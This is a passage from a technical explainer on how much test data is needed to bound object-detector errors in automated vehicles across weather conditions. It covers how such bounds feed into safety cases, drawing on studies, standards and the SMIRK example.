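With the same threshold, the FAP rose from 0.09 in clear weather to 0.17 in rain. The AUROC also rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856. The AUROC here measures how often a wrong box has a higher uncertainty than a correct one, which doesn't depend on how many wrong boxes there are.

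The detector produced more wrong boxes in rain. Their share of all boxes, before any threshold, was 33% in clear weather and 42% in rain. Suppose the threshold accepts 72% of correct boxes and 20% of wrong ones in both conditions (rates invented to fit the published results):

| | Correct boxes | Wrong boxes | Accepted, correct | Accepted, wrong | Wrong share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
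| Clear | 670 | 330 | 482 | 66 | 12% |
| Rain | 580 | 420 | 418 | 84 | 17% |

The threshold separates correct boxes from wrong ones equally well in both rows, but more wrong boxes pass it in rain because there are more to begin with. Patel and Jung measured the same rise, from 12% to 17%, when they counted all accepted boxes together.

The FAP rose further, from 9% to 17%, because it weights every frame equally. A frame's share of wrong boxes is 10% if one wrong box is accepted alongside nine correct ones, but 100% if the wrong box is the only one accepted. In rain, the wrong boxes were spread differently across the frames, which raised the average.

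The other transfers that failed show how unreliable the AUROC is as a warning:

| Transfer | AUROC | Wrong share of all boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | 0.729 → 0.655 | 19% → 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% |

The AUROC fell only with distance. It rose sharply from nuScenes to KITTI, but the threshold still failed on KITTI because the uncertainty scores there were lower overall. The median score for correct boxes was 0.12 on KITTI and 0.23 on nuScenes. A threshold tuned to the nuScenes scores accepted about 25% of the wrong boxes on KITTI, compared with 8% on nuScenes.

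The rain result comes from only 24 scenes. Their streets and traffic also differed from those in the clear-weather scenes, so the result doesn't show that the rain itself caused the extra wrong boxes. Patel and Jung took the weather from the scene descriptions, which don't include how hard it rained.

### How many recordings without a failure?

An engineer can calculate the minimum amount of data before she records any. Suppose each recording either passes or fails completely, and the true failure rate is just above the limit $\alpha$. The probability that $n$ independent recordings all pass is then about $(1-\alpha)^n$. If this is more than $\delta$, a perfect result is too likely to have come from a detector that breaks the limit. She therefore needs

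$$(1-\alpha)^n\le\delta,\qquad\text{or}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

The inequality changes direction because $\ln(1-\alpha)$ is negative. At $\delta=0.05$ and a small $\alpha$, the required sample size is about $3/\alpha$, which statisticians call the rule of three.

Patel and Jung needed one set of recordings to choose a threshold at $\delta=0.05$ and another to test it at 0.025. For each condition, the minimum is:

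| Limit | To choose a threshold | To test it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 | 65 |
| 5% | 59 | 72 | 131 |
| 1% | 299 | 368 | 667 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,688 | 6,683 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 36,887 | 66,843 |

These figures assume that no recording contains an accepted wrong box. If one recording fails completely, the required number of recordings under the binomial distribution rises from 299 to 473, and with two failures it rises to 628.

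The nuScenes validation set has 150 scenes, and each part of Patel and Jung's data contained 9 to 12 scenes with rain. Solving the formula for the limit gives

$$\alpha\ge 1-\delta^{1/n}.$$

Twelve perfect rain scenes therefore can't establish a limit below about 22%, or 26% at the stricter level for testing. Failure is easier to demonstrate because a few scenes full of wrong boxes may be enough.

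The same formula applies to missed objects. Limiting the miss rate to 1% with 95% confidence requires at least 299 images, about three times the minimum for conformal risk control.

Raising the confidence level requires far fewer extra recordings than tightening the limit. An engineer who wants a joint 95% guarantee for ten kinds of weather can divide $\delta$ by ten. At the 1% limit, this raises the minimum for choosing a threshold from 299 to 528 recordings per condition. Tightening the limit tenfold instead, to 0.1%, raises the minimum from 299 to 2,995.

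### Why frames half a second apart add little evidence

Annotators labelled the nuScenes recordings every half second, so a 20-second scene has about 40 labelled frames. If the detector mistakes spray behind a lorry for a car in one frame, it will probably make the same mistake in the next. Forty frames of the same empty street without a false detection provide little more evidence than one.

A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much the repetition matters. For $N$ frames in scenes of $m$ frames each, the effective number of independent frames is

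$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors in two frames of the same scene. The 24 rain scenes contain 968 frames. With $\rho=0.1$ they would be worth about 200 independent frames, with $\rho=0.5$ about 47, and with $\rho=1$ only 24. Patel and Jung have not measured this correlation but plan to. Until someone does, they treat the whole sequence as the unit.

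Even that may be too generous, because several nuScenes scenes can come from one continuous drive, with the same vehicle, day and weather. Similarly, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) calls the assumption of independence approximate at best for a car's safety monitor, because the monitor's successive decisions can depend on one another.

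Dividing frames at random also puts near-duplicates in both the selection data and the test data. Patel and Jung checked the nuScenes thresholds for distance and weather under the same conditions used to choose them. None of 112 checks failed when frames were divided at random, and 5 of 113 failed when whole sequences were kept together. Both results are consistent with the guarantee, which allows up to 7.5% to fail, but the near-duplicates may have made it easier for all 112 checks to pass.

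Labeling one frame from each of many drives, as BDD100K does, gives an engineer more independent evidence per label. The 667 recordings needed for a 1% limit would total less than four hours of video at 20 seconds each, but they should come from separate occasions. At one recording per car per rainy day, a single car in a city with 100 rainy days a year would need nearly seven years to collect them. Twenty cars in different, equally rainy cities would need about four months.

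### The same formula for whole vehicles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, used the zero-failure formula to calculate how far automated vehicles would have to drive to prove that they are safe. Their report for the research organisation RAND treats each mile as an independent trial. They compared the vehicles with American drivers in 2013, who had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table gives the miles needed for three claims, all with 95% confidence:

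| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if none occur in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Lower than the human rate, if truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row also requires an 80% chance that the test will detect the difference. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't show before release that a vehicle causes fewer deaths.

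These estimates cover all conditions together. If one mile in a hundred were foggy, it would take 27.5 billion miles of ordinary driving to collect the 275 million foggy miles needed to show that a car is no deadlier in fog than the average human driver is overall. Detection tests need far less data because engineers set much looser limits on individual errors, such as 1%. A limit on wrong boxes or missed objects doesn't give a crash rate, though, because most such errors don't cause a crash.

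### Reweighting the data

One way to need fewer new labels is to reuse old ones. In their paper on conformal risk control, Angelopoulos and colleagues multiply each calibration image's loss by

$$w(x)=\frac{\text{probability of image }x\text{ in the new conditions}}{\text{probability of image }x\text{ in the old conditions}}.$$

The detector in the earlier example misses 10% of objects by day and 35% at night. Suppose an engineer has 900 labelled daytime images and 100 from night. If the cars will do half their winter driving in the dark, she weights each night image by 5 and each daytime image by 0.56. This raises the estimated miss fraction from 12.5% to 22.5%.

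The reweighted estimate is less certain, because half of it now depends on 100 images. A common measure of the effective number of images is

$$\frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}\approx 360,$$

so her 1,000 images are worth about 360.

Reweighting requires the old data to include every kind of image that can occur in the new conditions. If the old data has no images from dense fog, reweighting can't make up for the gap. Reweighting also assumes that a given image would have the same correct labels in both conditions. That could fail if a faint grey shape was usually a bin in the old city but is usually a pedestrian in the new one.

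She also has to know the weights. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest estimating them with a classifier that separates old images from unlabelled new ones, but leave a full study to later work. *Stratified Learning* (2021) warns that weighted estimates can become much more variable as the number of input dimensions grows, and a camera image has millions of pixels. According to *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), capping the largest weights makes the estimate less variable but usually biases it. That paper also leaves the guarantee for estimated weights unfinished.

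Experiments give some reason to think a bound can carry over to other conditions. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) reports that estimated weights kept errors under control in three simulated shifts. But each shift depended on five or fewer numbers, so estimating the weights was a far simpler problem than telling a foggy street from a clear one.

### Starting with prior confidence

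Kalra and Paddock's calculation ignores everything that engineers know about a car before it drives. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, add this knowledge with a cautious form of Bayesian statistics. The engineer states how confident she is, $\theta$, that the car already meets a design goal $\epsilon$, such as a death rate one-hundredth of the human one. The method then assumes the least favourable distribution of risk that fits her statement. After $n$ miles without a death, her confidence that the true rate is no higher than $p$ is at least

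$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

Someone who starts out 90% confident that the car meets its design goal needs 69 million miles to reach 95% confidence that it is no deadlier than a human driver, compared with 476 million miles for someone who starts out 10% confident. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million lies between the two. The lower figure applies only if the 90% can be justified, for example by a simple backup system that engineers have verified thoroughly. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list post by someone who reanalysed Kalra and Paddock's problem, says that strong claims remain hard to prove and still depend heavily on people's prior confidence.

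Zhao and colleagues also calculated how much evidence from one city counts in another. Suppose the car has driven 69 million miles in city A without a death. If the engineer is 99% confident that city B is no more dangerous for the car, she needs about 19 million more miles there. If she is 80% confident, she needs 170 million, more than in city A, because the method does not include any separate confidence in the design goal for city B.

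This makes it hard to use evidence from clear weather to support a claim about fog. Few engineers would be even 80% confident that fog is no more dangerous than clear weather. If that confidence is 10% or less, and confidence in the design goal is 90%, the method gives no support for a claim about fog, however many miles the car has driven.

Test records also need to distinguish false alarms from misses. Salako and Muhammad show that records which list failures without this distinction can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

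### Stress tests and simulation

A manufacturer can deliberately record more rain, darkness and fog than its cars usually meet. This supplies the recordings that a separate test for each condition needs. If condition $c$ makes up a share $\pi_c$ of normal driving, the overall error is

$$A=\sum_c \pi_c A_c\le\max_c A_c,$$

where $A_c$ is the error in that condition. Meeting the limit in every condition therefore meets it for any mix of them. This holds only if each condition in the test resembles the same condition on the road, which a label as coarse as "rain" can't ensure.

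Engineers can test mostly scenarios in which they expect the car to fail. To turn the results into a failure rate for normal driving, they have to know how much more often each scenario occurs in the test than on the road. If they underestimate how common a dangerous scenario is on the road, the calculated rate will be too low. The rate will also leave out any kind of failure that nobody thought to test.

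A simulator can produce any number of foggy scenes, but more images don't always mean more independent evidence. A thousand fog densities added to one photograph still show only one street. A larger problem is that the detector may not fail equally often in simulated and real fog. Suppose the error rate is at most 0.5% in simulation and the limit is 1%. The engineer then has to show that real fog adds no more than half a percentage point, and a comparison that precise would take hundreds of independent real recordings. She could need fewer if she compared simulated and real fog at light densities, which are easier to record, but she would have to assume that the difference is the same in dense fog, and the light-fog recordings can't test that.

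## How does this evidence support a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A bound on missed objects can be part of that evidence, but a missed object hurts someone only if it leads to a collision. The manufacturer therefore has to show how often missed objects lead to collisions, and in which weather.

### From acceptable risk to a target for the detector

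The argument usually starts with the whole vehicle and works down to the detector. For a car on a motorway it might run as follows, with figures from a model described below:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | At most one severe collision in a million hours of driving |
| Hazardous event | The car fails to brake for a slower or stopped vehicle ahead |
| Perception requirement | At most one severe miss in 200,000 hours |
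| Target for each condition | Separate limits for clear days, rain and darkness |
| Evidence | Recordings, simulations and track tests in each condition |
| Remaining doubt | Weather that nobody tested and objects that nobody labelled |

The argument fails if any step is unsupported. For example, if nobody derived the detector's target from the acceptable risk, meeting that target in rain is only weak evidence that the car is safe in rain.

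### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262, the car industry's established safety standard, covers hazards from electrical and electronic parts that malfunction. A detector can miss a pedestrian in fog even when no part is faulty. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases. Its subject is safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from the limits of a function that is working as built.

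Under ISO 21448, engineers look for triggering conditions, such as heavy rain, that can make the system react hazardously. They judge how the system responds to each one, change the system if the response is unacceptable, and test the result. The remaining risk must meet acceptance criteria for the whole vehicle.

*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) explains that the standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers can test the known hazardous scenarios directly, but they have to search for the unknown ones. Each one they find is then added to the known group.

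ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) deals with artificial intelligence in road vehicles. According to *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, by Patel and Jung, it covers AI systems that meet their safety requirements for only some inputs. Developers must identify these cases and report them to the team that builds the larger system. If a detector finds enough pedestrians by day but not at night, the vehicle's designers need to know before they decide when the car may drive itself.

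UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the safety case for a complete autonomous product. It lists topics the case must address and calls for independent assessment, but it doesn't set a maximum share of pedestrians that the product may fail to detect.

The most detailed guidance for the learned component comes from the University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It has six stages:

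1. Define the component's role in the vehicle.
2. Turn the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the component.
3. Specify and collect the data.
4. Train the model and check it on internal test data.
5. Verify it on data that had no influence on training.
6. Install it in the system and test the whole.

Each stage ends with a written argument. The complete method involves 34 items of evidence, including requirements, datasets, test results and these arguments. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) points out that standards such as ISO 21448 still leave each company to collect its evidence and argue that it is sufficient.

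### How a missed frame becomes a collision

In the stopped-car scenario that Salvi and colleagues used to test their fuzzy monitor, 14 consecutive missed frames (nine to lose the track and five more) lead to a crash. If the detector misses 20% of frames and the misses are independent, the probability of 14 in a row is

$$0.2^{14}\approx 1.6\times 10^{-10},$$

or 1.6 in 10 billion. But misses in fog tend to persist. Let $c$ be the probability that the detector misses a frame after missing the one before. The probability of 14 misses is then $0.2\,c^{13}$:

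| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Probability of 14 misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | 1.6 in 10 billion |
| 50% | 1 in 41,000 |
| 80% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 5.1% |
| 99% | 17.5% |
| 100% | 20% |

The overall miss fraction is 20% in every row. Salvi and colleagues assume that the automated car travels at 40 km/h and meets a stopped car every 500 metres, or 80 an hour. It would crash about once in 76 million hours if misses were independent between frames, but 16 times an hour if the detector missed each stopped car in either all 14 frames or none.

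For the car to go 100,000 hours between crashes, $c$ would have to be no higher than about one third. Engineers can't calculate $c$ from recall or mAP. They can measure it from labelled video, but not from BDD100K's detection labels, which cover only one frame of each recording.

Salvi and colleagues avoid the question in their safety case by counting every hazardous miss as a crash. They put the rate of such misses at 23% and the share of frames with a stopped car ahead at 0.22%. Multiplied together, these give 0.00051 crashes per frame, or about 18 an hour at ten frames a second. No safety expert could accept that result, though Salvi and colleagues leave the decision to one.

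The calculation treats correlated misses conservatively, but its bound is too loose to support a claim of safety. The 23% figure is also hard to reconcile with the same study's test of monitors, in which only about 0.5% of images contained a hazardous miss.

### From perception errors to time between collisions

A more general model comes from Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*. The team, from Intel and the driver-assistance company Mobileye, calculates the mean time between failures (MTBF), where a failure is a collision. A perception error causes one only if it happens in a dangerous situation. For missed vehicles on a motorway, the collision rate is

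$$\lambda=\sum_i p_i\,\lambda_i\,s_i,\qquad \mathrm{MTBF}=\frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of time the car spends in speed range $i$, $\lambda_i$ is the rate of severe misses, and $s_i$ is the probability of a dangerous situation. A miss is severe if it could cause a collision with serious or fatal injuries.

The team estimated the situations from HighD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. They counted a situation as dangerous if the vehicle ahead was braking, or if the car behind was closing in and less than five seconds from reaching it.

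| Speed | Share of driving time | Share of that time in a dangerous situation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% | 7.2% |
| 100–130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% | 11.3% |
| 130–180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% | 1.4% |

The products add up to 19.9%, so about one severe miss in five would cause a collision. German accident statistics suggest that human drivers go about 130,000 motorway hours between severe accidents. For a car to go 100,000 hours between severe accidents, it could have at most one severe miss in 20,000 hours, and for a million hours, at most one in 200,000.

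Oboril and colleagues then applied the model to the lidar detector PointPillars. In 1.4 hours of recordings from the company Lyft, the detector had three severe misses lasting 17 frames in total, or about 12 missed frames an hour. At that rate, the model predicts a collision roughly every 25 minutes.

The result is weak evidence about production cars, because the detector was an academic one that found about 90% of objects, and the team expects a real vehicle with several kinds of sensor to do much better. They also assumed that every missed vehicle was standing still. They combined the Lyft recordings with situations from German motorways because no large enough set of motorway recordings was public.

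The model also treats each frame as a new situation. Counting the 17 missed frames as three misses would increase the time between collisions from 25 minutes to 2.3 hours. Oboril and colleagues point out that one miss lasting 500 frames counts the same as 100 misses of five frames each. In the stopped-car scenario, the long miss would cause a crash but the short ones would not, because the tracker bridges gaps of up to eight frames. The team plans to add the duration of misses to the model.

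The model also assumes that misses and dangerous situations are independent. Fog can cause both, because it hides vehicles and makes drivers brake suddenly. The model allows a separate calculation for each kind of weather, which would account for this, but each calculation needs its own data. By the rule of three, showing a rate of no more than one severe miss in 20,000 hours takes about 60,000 labelled hours with no severe misses.

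### Excluding dangerous weather

A manufacturer can restrict the operational design domain (ODD) to reduce risk without improving the detector. As an invented example, suppose fog makes up 1% of driving time, and severe misses are 50 times as frequent and dangerous situations twice as common in fog as in clear weather. There are then 100 times as many collisions per hour in fog, so fog accounts for about half of all collisions. Excluding fog would roughly halve the collision rate and reduce driving time by only 1%.

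Patel and Jung connect this choice to the outcome of their transfer test for wrong boxes:

| Outcome | What engineers should do |
|---|---|
| The threshold meets the limit | Use it there, if the detector also meets a target for missed objects |
| The threshold exceeds the limit | Choose another threshold, restrict the ODD or the function, or add protection in tracking, fusion or planning |
| The data can't settle it | Record more, and treat the condition as unverified |
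| No threshold qualified in the original condition | Record more there, or ask for a larger share of the vehicle's risk budget |

Authorities can impose limits too. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (Ploeg, de Gelder and colleagues, 2021) proposed an approval procedure for Singapore when ISO 21448 was still a draft. A car that had passed a design review, simulations and physical tests could drive on public roads, possibly only in certain areas or conditions. Its developer would have to upload driving data almost in real time.

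### SMIRK, a public safety case

Manufacturers rarely publish their safety cases. Borg and colleagues published a complete one, along with the software and data, for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. They warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

SMIRK's ODD is deliberately small. It covers straightforward country roads at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who walks or runs in a straight line. The weather is clear, the sun is overhead and the sensors are clean. Fog, rain, snow, darkness and low sun are outside the ODD. Even with these restrictions, the safety case needed all 34 AMLAS items.

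The team identified two hazards. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, which could be fatal, although the driver could still brake. It could also brake for something that isn't a pedestrian, which the driver could do nothing to prevent. They then set requirements for the part of SMIRK that recognises pedestrians, including:

- It must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%.
- It must miss no more than 7% of them within 50 metres.
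- It must raise no more than one false alarm per 1,000 images.
- In 99% of sequences of five images, it must miss a pedestrian in at most one image.
- It must place pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position.

The requirement for five-image sequences partly addresses consecutive misses. It is also stricter than it looks, because a detector that missed 7% of images independently would pass in only about 96% of sequences, and it would have to miss no more than 3.3% to reach 99%. But the requirement doesn't limit how long the detector can miss an object in the remaining 1%, which could include a pedestrian who goes undetected for two seconds.

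The team took the 93% figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked that SMIRK could reach it, rather than deriving it from an acceptable collision rate. This is reasonable for a demonstration, but a manufacturer would have to justify the number based on the vehicle's risk.

### How SMIRK was tested

The simulator produced 4,928 scenes with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes such as cones and spheres. The team trained the detector, YOLOv5s, on three pedestrian figures and reserved three others for the final check: a woman in business clothes, a child and a construction worker. Engineers who had not helped develop the model ran that check.

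To test the whole system, the team listed 2,430 combinations of position, speed, direction and appearance, then reduced them to 25 scenarios that include every pair of values at least once. They also repeated the scenarios with random changes of up to 10%.

Testing every pair of conditions instead of every combination saves a lot of work, but it can miss failures that occur only when three conditions combine. A system might pass in rain at night, in rain with oncoming headlights, and at night with oncoming headlights, yet fail when all three occur together.

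Borg and colleagues consider the evidence sufficient for SMIRK's learned component within its ODD. They also acknowledge that their simulated data is weakest for objects SMIRK should ignore. For example, a smooth cone in an empty landscape poorly represents the many objects beside a real road.

### An input check that stops the car from braking

When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, YOLOv5s checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it detects one, a second network, called an autoencoder, compresses the image and reconstructs it. A large difference between the original and the reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike the training data, so SMIRK rejects the detection and doesn't brake.

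The check therefore protects against needless braking but not against missed pedestrians. It runs only after YOLOv5s has detected someone, and it can turn a correct detection into a miss. Once the check rejects an object, SMIRK ignores it for the rest of the encounter. The team switched the check off for objects closer than 10 metres because its results at that range were highly unreliable.

SMIRK reacts to a pedestrian only if both the radar and the camera detect them. If the radar missed 5% of pedestrians (an invented figure), the camera missed the permitted 7%, and the misses were independent, SMIRK would fail to react to about 12% of pedestrians.

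The team also chose the confidence threshold, 0.448, to meet the limit on false alarms. All these choices make sense for a system that assists an attentive driver. They would be much harder to defend in an automated car, where nobody is ready to brake for a pedestrian whom the software has rejected as unfamiliar. Fog makes images look unfamiliar, so it might make the car more likely to ignore a pedestrian.

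### Scores that don't measure safety

Many safety arguments use standard detection scores as requirements. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) shows that even intersection over union (IoU) can rate a less safe prediction above a safer one. A predicted box that has the right height but covers only two-thirds of a pedestrian's width has an IoU of 0.67, so it passes the usual test, but a planner might steer the vehicle through the uncovered third. A box twice as wide and 1.2 times as high as the pedestrian covers her completely, yet it fails because its IoU is only 0.42.

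Borg and colleagues noticed the same problem in SMIRK. Some boxes with an IoU of 0.3 or 0.4 counted as false alarms, although braking would have been correct. They kept IoU because it is simple to explain to an assessor, but also tested whether the whole system brakes. These tests can show where the score is misleading, but only in the scenarios the team chose to run.

Cheng and colleagues define a detection as safe if the predicted box contains the whole labelled box. In their example, they measure how much the boxes in the training images would have to grow, then enlarge every later box to 1.9 times its width and 1.2 times its height. Their argument that the enlarged boxes cover pedestrians had two premises:

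- Whatever holds for the detector on the training images also holds throughout the ODD.
- On the training images, the enlarged boxes cover the labels.

The argument failed when it was first written as a formal proof. The proof also needed the premise that the labels cover the pedestrians, and the geometric rule that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C. Without the formal proof, an engineer who was certain of both original premises might have declared the conclusion certain too.

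The proof's assumptions about the detector and the labels may not hold in bad weather, and enlarging bounding boxes doesn't help when the detector misses a pedestrian entirely. An assessor can still use the proof to identify exactly which claims need evidence.

### How often does each kind of weather occur?

An overall collision rate depends on how much driving is done in each condition. In the invented fog example, raising fog from 1% to 3% of driving time doubles the rate. A fleet's rate could double this way if it moved from a dry city to a foggy valley, even if its software stayed the same.

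Salvi and colleagues took these shares from the images in BDD100K. But the dataset is split evenly between day and night, which doesn't match when most cars are driven. Patel and Jung leave the vehicle manufacturer to determine the frequencies, which it can do using weather records and data from its own cars.

Even if the detector meets the same target in every condition, the mix of weather still affects collision risk, because a miss can do more harm on a wet road, where cars need longer to stop.

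### Conditions that nobody thought of

Engineers can't test a triggering condition that they haven't identified. The reflective strips that made a pedestrian dummy undetectable to two production cars are a good example of a condition that is easy to miss, since drivers would expect the strips to help.

Borg and colleagues used a statistical method to estimate how many problems their reviewers had overlooked in SMIRK's written requirements. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 problems, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The estimated total is

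$$\frac{20\times 15}{10}=30.$$

The reviewers have found 25 different problems between them, so about five remain. Two safety teams could use the same method on their lists of triggering conditions. The estimate would be too low if both teams tended to think of the same obvious conditions, which seems likely.

ISO 21448 requires engineers to show that the car is sufficiently unlikely to meet a hazardous scenario they don't know about, but not to find every such scenario. Ploeg and colleagues' monitored deployment would help, because each new scenario found on the road could become a test. It would also expose the public to scenarios that the developer hadn't foreseen, so the early limits on where and when the car may drive would have to be strict.

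### Leaving the design domain while driving

If the car in the invented example had to avoid fog but failed to recognise it in a tenth of its foggy hours, its collision rate would still be about 10% higher than in clear weather alone. Patel and Jung point out that when a car uses a rain signal to choose a threshold, errors in that signal must also count towards the detector's limit.

Salvi and colleagues' ODD shows how hard it is to define the boundary. It permits clear, overcast, partly cloudy and snowy weather, but not rain or fog. It also excludes clear nights on city streets if the image has a brightness of 18.167, a contrast of 2.18 and a clearness of 0.12. A car would almost never measure exactly these values, and the specification gives no range around them. The team assumes that a separate monitor will enforce the ODD, and admits that a single example may represent a condition poorly.

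A manufacturer can leave a margin. If tests support driving at a visibility of 100 metres, the car could start to slow down at 200. This gives it time to react when fog thickens gradually, but less time when it drives into a fog bank. The safety case also has to cover stopping, because Waymo cars have stopped in fog and blocked a San Francisco street.

### Software updates

Retraining a detector can change which pedestrians it misses and what its confidence scores mean, so a threshold that met its limit before the update may not meet it afterward. Patel and Jung found that a threshold chosen for one detector could fail on another with the same design, although the data had also changed.

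Cheng and colleagues suggest revising only the affected parts of the argument when the detector is updated. In their proof, engineers could keep the geometric rule and the claim that labels cover pedestrians, because neither mentions the detector. They would have to support the other two premises again, because those do mention it.

Engineers can run a new detector on all the old labelled recordings, including rare ones of dense fog, and compare the results, which is easier than repeating test drives. But if they keep choosing the version that scores best on the same recordings, those recordings begin to influence development and no longer provide the independent check that AMLAS requires. The manufacturer would need to keep some recordings out of development and regularly add new ones, which take longest to collect for the rarest weather.
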